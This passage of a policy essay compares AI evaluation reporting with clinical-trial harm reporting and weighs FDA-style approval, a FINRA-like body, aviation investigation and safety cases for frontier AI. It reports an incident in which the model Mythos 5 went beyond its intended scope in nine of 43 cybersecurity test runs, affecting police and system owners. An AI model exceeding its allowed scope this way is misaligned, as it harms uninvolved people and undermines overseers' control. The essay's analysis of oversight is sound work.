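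A rule for AI evaluations would therefore need deadlines for both checking the records and reporting. Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR's outside investigation, it noticed that the scan had left out some transcripts. Only then did it find a fourth incident, from January.

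The people at risk are also different. Trial participants have agreed to take part, whereas the police and the owners of the 15 systems had not. But causes are often easier to trace in an evaluation. A patient's heart attack might have happened without the drug, while the log of an evaluation records which model submitted which form. It may still be unclear whether to blame the model or the people who set up the test, and Anthropic changed its emphasis between July and September. The drug regulation states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, so companies can report an event before settling its cause.

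Readers also need to know how many runs there were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the tests and had deliberately left internet access on. A model report could give this rate for every agentic test and say how the evaluators looked for harm and how long they took to find it.

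Medical researchers often neglect harms too. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues point out in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (2022) that trial reports often omit information on harms or present it inconsistently. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, a review, checked eight papers against CONSORT's extension on harms. The median paper satisfied half of the items, and none reached the reviewers' 70% threshold. AI evaluators would do better to follow the rules for reporting harms than to imitate the typical medical paper.

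### Who can refuse

A journal can reject a trial report and a regulator can keep the drug off the market, but AI developers publish their own reports. Their disclosure may be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers reveal.

Many journals endorse checklists without enforcing them, so this difference is smaller for journals than it appears. The FDA's power matters more, because it gave the agency the records that later exposed the unpublished antidepressant trials. No one has similar records of the tests that AI developers have run.

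Some people therefore want to copy drug approval itself. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. A regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may enter the next stage, such as selling it.

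The main argument for such a system is that it produces evidence. Meyers West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. They add that rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine cost, but a company that needs approval can't sell without it. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because they earn most from their newest products and the agency will judge the next one.

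Opponents of FDA-style approval for AI emphasize the harm from delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. It also argues that large firms can afford the approval process while start-ups and universities can't. Delay does real harm, but the harm is easy to overstate because people would keep the models they already have. A two-month delay would mean they miss two months of the improvement.

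The worry about large firms is stronger, though regulators could exempt small models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. If so, the small number of frontier developers would make approval easier to run, and approval might help keep that number small.

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make approval workable for drugs, though they take no position on whether it is the best policy. Frontier AI meets several of these conditions poorly. A drug regulator can identify a molecule, but an AI regulator would have to decide whether a model with new tools or extra training is a new product. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Drug trials are hard to hide because they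 involve hospitals and registration, whereas a developer can test a model privately. Risks can also spread from one AI system to others, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying a system.

These are good reasons not to copy the FDA exactly, but regulation created some of the conditions. As Carpenter and Ezell observe, the law helped define what counts as a new drug, and registration made trials visible. A government could likewise make developers register each major test before running it. The lack of a known list of harms is harder to fix by law. The AI Now Institute (2024) sees approval before release as potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, but concedes that it may suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others. For example, a tool for a single medical use fits the conditions much better than a general-purpose model.

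The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that the White House's executive order on frontier AI had already created an approval system in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed a release, reportedly at the White House's request. Nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. This is a strong objection to a veto without published criteria, but a weaker one to approval in general, because a regulator could name its tests and thresholds in advance, much as clinical trial investigators name a primary outcome.

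### Brokers, aircraft and safety cases

AI regulation could also follow a model other than drug approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the AI industry and the US government might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could change its testing rules faster than a legislature could, but it would depend on the companies it oversees, as outside evaluators already do.

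AI evaluation could also be compared with aviation. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, Anderljung and colleagues compare licences for frontier models with those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Aviation's system for learning from accidents may be an even more useful model. Many countries have accident investigators, independent of airlines and manufacturers, who work to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. An equivalent body for AI could have examined the misconfigured cybersecurity tests without waiting for a contract between Anthropic and METR. The comparison is weaker for AI failures that are harder to notice than a plane crash, such as the false murder tip, which went unnoticed for more than two months.

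Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case suits the search for a model's maximum ability better than a trial report does, because the developer has to argue that its tests would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step in the argument, such as the assumption that attackers won't have better tools than the evaluators.

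A persuasive safety case can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, a weakness that METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests.
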